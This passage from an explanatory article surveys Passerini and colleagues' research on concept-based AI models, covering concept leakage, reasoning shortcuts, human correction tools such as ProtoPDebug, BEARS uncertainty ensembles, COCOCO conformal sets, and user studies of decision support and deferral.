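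The same three researchers gave a general account of leakage in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023). Take a label Y that depends only on factors G′ that the concepts M are supposed to ignore. Leakage Λ is the average log-likelihood of the best predictor that uses the concepts, minus that of the best predictor that doesn't. They prove that

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G′; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In the digit test the label contains one bit, and 64% accuracy means that the concepts reveal at least about 0.06 bits of it.

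Marconato and colleagues also prove that *aligned* concepts cannot leak. A learned concept is aligned if it depends on only one human concept and, on average, always rises or always falls as that concept increases. A person who could vary each human concept separately would then see which learned concept responded, and could give it the same name. The guarantee applies only where alignment holds, and an extractor aligned on its training data may lose alignment on unfamiliar inputs, such as a 7 shown to a network that has seen only 4s and 5s. In that test, people had annotated every training image correctly, and annotating more 4s and 5s would not have stopped the leak.

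## What human feedback adds, and where it fails

People can teach a concept-based model what its concepts mean, check the concepts it marks as doubtful, and make the final decision with its support. Passerini's group has studied all three roles, and the evidence is strongest for teaching.

### Supplying the meaning

Passerini's research interests include *preference elicitation*, in which a program learns what a person wants by asking questions, such as which of two options is better. Passerini and Teso worked on a constructive version that designs new options instead of choosing from a fixed list. Like the stairway program, it learns weights for soft constraints, but from one person's answers. These answers show how much the person values features that an engineer has already defined, whereas a network that processes images also needs feedback about what the features are.

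The most direct feedback of this kind is *concept supervision*, in which people annotate the concepts in some training images as well as the label. Under the stop rule, 27 lookup tables fit the labels without concept annotations. Annotating the pedestrian-only scene leaves the extractor one acceptable reading of it instead of three, which reduces the number of tables to 9. Then annotating the red-light-only scene leaves 3, and also annotating the scene that has both leaves only the intended table. Annotating the empty road adds nothing, because the label "go" already determines its concepts.

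Annotating a single concept can be enough. If people mark only whether each scene contains a pedestrian, the same four tables remain as when the model also learns the ambulance task. An ambulance that has to stop only for pedestrians could safely use any of the four.

These counts assume that the extractor treats all pictures of the same scene alike. A real network might learn the annotated pictures and still misread a pedestrian at dusk, so people have to annotate many examples of each scene. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) notes that concept supervision can prevent shortcuts but is expensive and rarely available.

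### Correcting concepts after training

A person can inspect what a model has learned and reject the bad parts, instead of annotating images in advance. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), by Bontempelli, Giunchiglia, Passerini and colleagues, introduces a tool for this called ProtoPDebug. It works on networks that classify a picture by comparing its regions with learned patches, such as a wing or a beak. The patches act as unnamed concepts.

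For each patch, the tool displays the training images that match it best. The user rejects a patch that has picked up something irrelevant and can approve a good one. The tool then retrains the network to minimise

ordinary loss + λ₁F − λ₂R.

F is the strongest response of a class's patches to any rejected region, and R is their weakest response to any approved region, both averaged over the classes. The engineer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The user then inspects the new patches, and the process repeats until the user finds nothing to reject.

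Rejecting something once covers every image in which it appears, which takes much less work than marking irrelevant pixels image by image. A rejection can also apply to a single class, so a user can forbid snow as evidence for "wolf" but keep it for "winter".

In a controlled test, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of three of five bird species, but not to the test pictures. After three corrections, one per square, the network scored as well on the test as a network trained without the squares. A rival method failed to reach that score even with pixel annotations for every training picture.

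Natural backgrounds were harder to deal with. After the user rejected tree branches as a sign of one species, the network began to rely on a chain, and the user had to reject that too. Two rounds of feedback raised the average F1 score on five species from 0.56 to 0.62.

The researchers also tried the tool on chest X-rays, where an earlier classifier had detected COVID-19 from marks on the images and differences in how hospitals took them. Corrections raised the F1 score on X-rays from other sources from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still a poor result. A program that called every test image positive would score 0.51 on the positive class. The user also has to know which patches are medically irrelevant, so the method depends on an expert's knowledge and patience.

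### Can another model do the annotating?

Because experts are expensive, engineers increasingly get concept annotations from vision-language models, which are trained on images paired with text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these models with human annotators. On bird photographs, 97% of the concepts the best model reported were really there (its precision), and it found 90% of the concepts present (its recall). On celebrity faces, the best precision was 69% and the best recall 67%. On computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, the most precise model had a precision of only 32% and a recall of 30%.

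The study used CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA. Today's models are far more capable, so these percentages probably understate what an engineer could get in late 2026. But the study found that classifiers trained on poor annotations could still predict labels well, so checking only the labels may not reveal the problem. Someone still has to compare a sample of the annotations with human judgement.

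A follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), combines the two sources. A pretrained vision model places similar images close together, and experts annotate a few hundred of them. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from nearby examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, then extends the annotations to the other images. The system asks the experts about the concepts with the most uncertain predictions.

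The table gives F1 scores for the concepts. The middle column shows the version that uses CLIP, and the column before it shows the best of three systems without expert annotations.

| Images | Model annotations only | 340 images with expert annotations | All training images annotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
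| Birds | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

In the shapes task, 340 images are less than 1% of the training set. One system without expert annotations scored 0.96 on labels in that task but 0.57 on concepts.

So the objection that annotation takes too much work is weaker than it looks, but it still partly holds. Each bird image has 112 concepts, and annotating 340 images in full would take 38,080 yes-or-no judgements. The experiments used annotations from existing datasets, so they didn't measure how long real experts would need. Even full annotation doesn't guarantee concepts free of leakage. In the 2025 study, the standard model trained on human annotations leaked information on all three datasets, most of all on the celebrity faces.

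### Making ambiguity visible

Without enough annotations, a model can at least indicate which concepts are ambiguous. But a network that has learned a reasoning shortcut usually predicts the wrong concepts with high confidence, so a user can't tell them from the right ones. Marconato and colleagues designed BEARS to lower that confidence without lowering label accuracy.

BEARS trains several concept extractors to predict the labels well while disagreeing about the concepts, then averages their answers. Suppose one extractor classifies both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another classifies both as "pedestrian". Each is confident, but their average gives each concept a probability of 0.5. The car still stops, because both answers imply "stop". If both extractors recognise green lights correctly, the average stays confident about green.

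Formally, BEARS looks for the greatest uncertainty (entropy) about the concepts among models that predict the labels well. Under the stop rule, each "stop" scene then gets a probability of 1/3 for each of three readings: only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. The probability of "pedestrian" is therefore 2/3 whether or not there is a pedestrian. A passenger learns that the car has some reason to stop and that the system can't identify it. This is better than a confident false explanation, but it doesn't help decide whether an ambulance should drive on.

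Marconato and colleagues report that BEARS made the confidence of three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor more reliable on four datasets, including driving scenes. The uncertainty estimates also helped them choose which concepts to annotate, so the method can reduce the annotation needed. However, it requires training several networks, and their proof assumes a large enough ensemble and images that fully determine the true concepts. If all the extractors learn the same shortcut, their agreement will look like well-founded confidence.

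### Sets of answers that obey the rules

Many people find probabilities hard to interpret. *Conformal prediction* instead returns a set of plausible answers. An engineer takes some examples with known answers, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit each one, and sets a threshold that about 90% of them meet. For a new image, the system returns every answer that meets the threshold. This set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, provided that the new images come from the same source as the engineer's examples.

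Separate sets for concepts and labels can contradict each other. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), which Passerini co-authored, introduces COCOCO, a method that always removes these contradictions in one pass. For example, a model that adds two handwritten digits might have the concept set {(3,4), (3,5), (4,5)} and the label set {7, 8, 11}. COCOCO deletes (4,5) because its sum, 9, is not in the label set, and deletes 11 because neither remaining pair adds up to it.

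The deletions lower the guarantee from 90% to 80%, assuming the rules are correct and complete. If the concept set and the label set each miss the truth at most 10% of the time, at least one of them may miss it up to 20% of the time.

On chest X-rays, COCOCO returned 2.9 combinations of concepts on average, and 83% of its sets included the true one. A method that revises only the labels returned 5.3 on average and included the true one 91% of the time. On a digit task designed to cause reasoning shortcuts, the label-only method returned all 100 possible pairs, which rules nothing out, while COCOCO returned about 12 and included the right pair 90% of the time. On restaurant reviews, COCOCO's sets averaged 53 combinations, too many for a person to read. A variant lets the user limit the size of the sets. With a limit of two labels and five combinations on the X-rays, the sets included the true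 label 91% of the time and the true concepts 89% of the time.

COCOCO still needs human annotation, because its calibration examples need known concepts. Its guarantee is an average over all cases, so a system could meet it while regularly missing pedestrians at dusk. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that very large concept spaces, such as that of the BDD-OIA driving scenes, are a bottleneck.

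### Do people and machines decide better together?

TANGO, the project Passerini coordinates, aims for more than better explanations. The University of Trento's 2023 press release describes a symbiosis in which people and machines share values, goals and beliefs and achieve together what neither could alone. The planned case studies cover pregnancy and postpartum care, surgery, lending and public policy. In the abstract of his postponed Padua talk, Passerini makes the stronger claim that *only* deep mutual understanding can let people and machines achieve far better results together than separately.

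This is difficult because even a wrong answer can come with a solid-looking explanation, and Passerini warns about both convincing errors and automation bias. In the interview, Passerini says non-experts are especially prone to this bias and mentions the fear that people who delegate too much will lose their critical sense. An explanation therefore helps only if it makes people better at rejecting wrong answers.

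Bogani, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Participants classified either ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or ten birds as one of two sparrow species. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. The table shows how often participants were right.

| What people saw | Emails | Birds |
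|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that they could change | 83% | 83% |

With concepts, people did better than they did alone and beat the model's 80% by two or three points, which is well short of "far better". Overall, the groups that saw concepts were not significantly more accurate than those that saw only the label.

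The concepts seemed to reduce automation bias on the emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts. In the bird task, people who could change the concepts corrected 33% of the wrong ones and changed only 5% of the right ones. But in both tasks, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the birds to 86%, significantly above the label-only group, although the people who changed concepts may simply have been more motivated.

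### Defer, guide or disclose

In *learning to defer*, the model decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a person. This saves work, but the person gets the hardest cases without help. Banerjee, Teso, Sayin and Passerini made this criticism in 2024 and proposed *learning to guide*, in which the model writes guidance for each case and the person makes every decision. This keeps a human responsible throughout, but it saves less work, and misleading guidance could sway the person.

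Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, a team that includes Passerini, also leave every decision to the person but show advice only when it is likely to help. For a case *x*, let r₀(x) be the chance that a person makes a mistake without the advice and r₁(x) the chance with it. The value of showing it is

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

Suppose advice cuts the error rate on one case from 30% to 10% and raises it on another from 20% to 35%. The value of advice, measured as the reduction in error rate, is 0.20 for the first case and −0.15 for the second, so the system should show advice only on the first. If it can show advice only a limited number of times, it should choose the cases with the highest positive values. The same person can't decide the same case afresh both with and without advice, so the researchers estimate the two error rates from different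 people.

In recorded decisions about emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always saw it. Showing advice on at most 30% of the emails raised accuracy to about 81%. Bogani and colleagues had found that advice helped with emails but had picked difficult ones, so the benefit may depend on how hard the cases are.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies with 545 people in total. Each person classified 20 emails or 20 noisy photographs. Some people decided when to ask for advice, up to a limit of 6 or 14 items, and the learned policy decided for the others. People classified 80% of the photographs correctly when the policy decided and 77% when they decided themselves. For the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which was not a significant difference.

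One possible reason is that people were less willing to accept advice they hadn't requested. On the emails that the policy would select, they followed 85% of the advice that appeared automatically and 96% of the advice they had asked for. If the group given automatic advice had always followed it, its accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. But people who ask for advice may already be unsure and readier to accept it, so the difference doesn't prove that unrequested advice put people off. The studies also had no group without advice, so they can't show how much the advice helped.

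Following more of the advice would have helped here because most of it was right. With a less accurate model, following the advice as often would be automation bias, so designers can't simply aim for more compliance.

### When the machine skews the workload

Deferral can also change how well people judge. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), a study by Trento researchers without Passerini, first showed that common deferral methods can pass people a very uneven mix of cases. About 3% of the training images in a chest X-ray dataset belonged to the rarer class. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all cases, they passed on between 38% and 48% of that class.

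The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some saw equal numbers of each, and others saw 90% of one class and 10% of the other. People were right about smooth galaxies 72% of the time in the balanced group, but only 62% of the time when most were smooth. Accuracy on galaxies that were not smooth also fell when they were the majority.

Across all the pictures people saw, accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the skewed groups, but the overall effect of group was not statistically significant (p = .735). This is probably because the statistical model weights both classes equally, so better performance on the rare class cancels out the losses on the common one. In practice, most cases belong to the common class, so the losses would matter more.

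People may have expected a more even mix and started to doubt a long run of identical answers. In the skewed groups, the longer the run before someone changed their answer, the more likely the change was to be wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were online volunteers rather than astronomers. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven. This would take little effort, but they haven't tested it.
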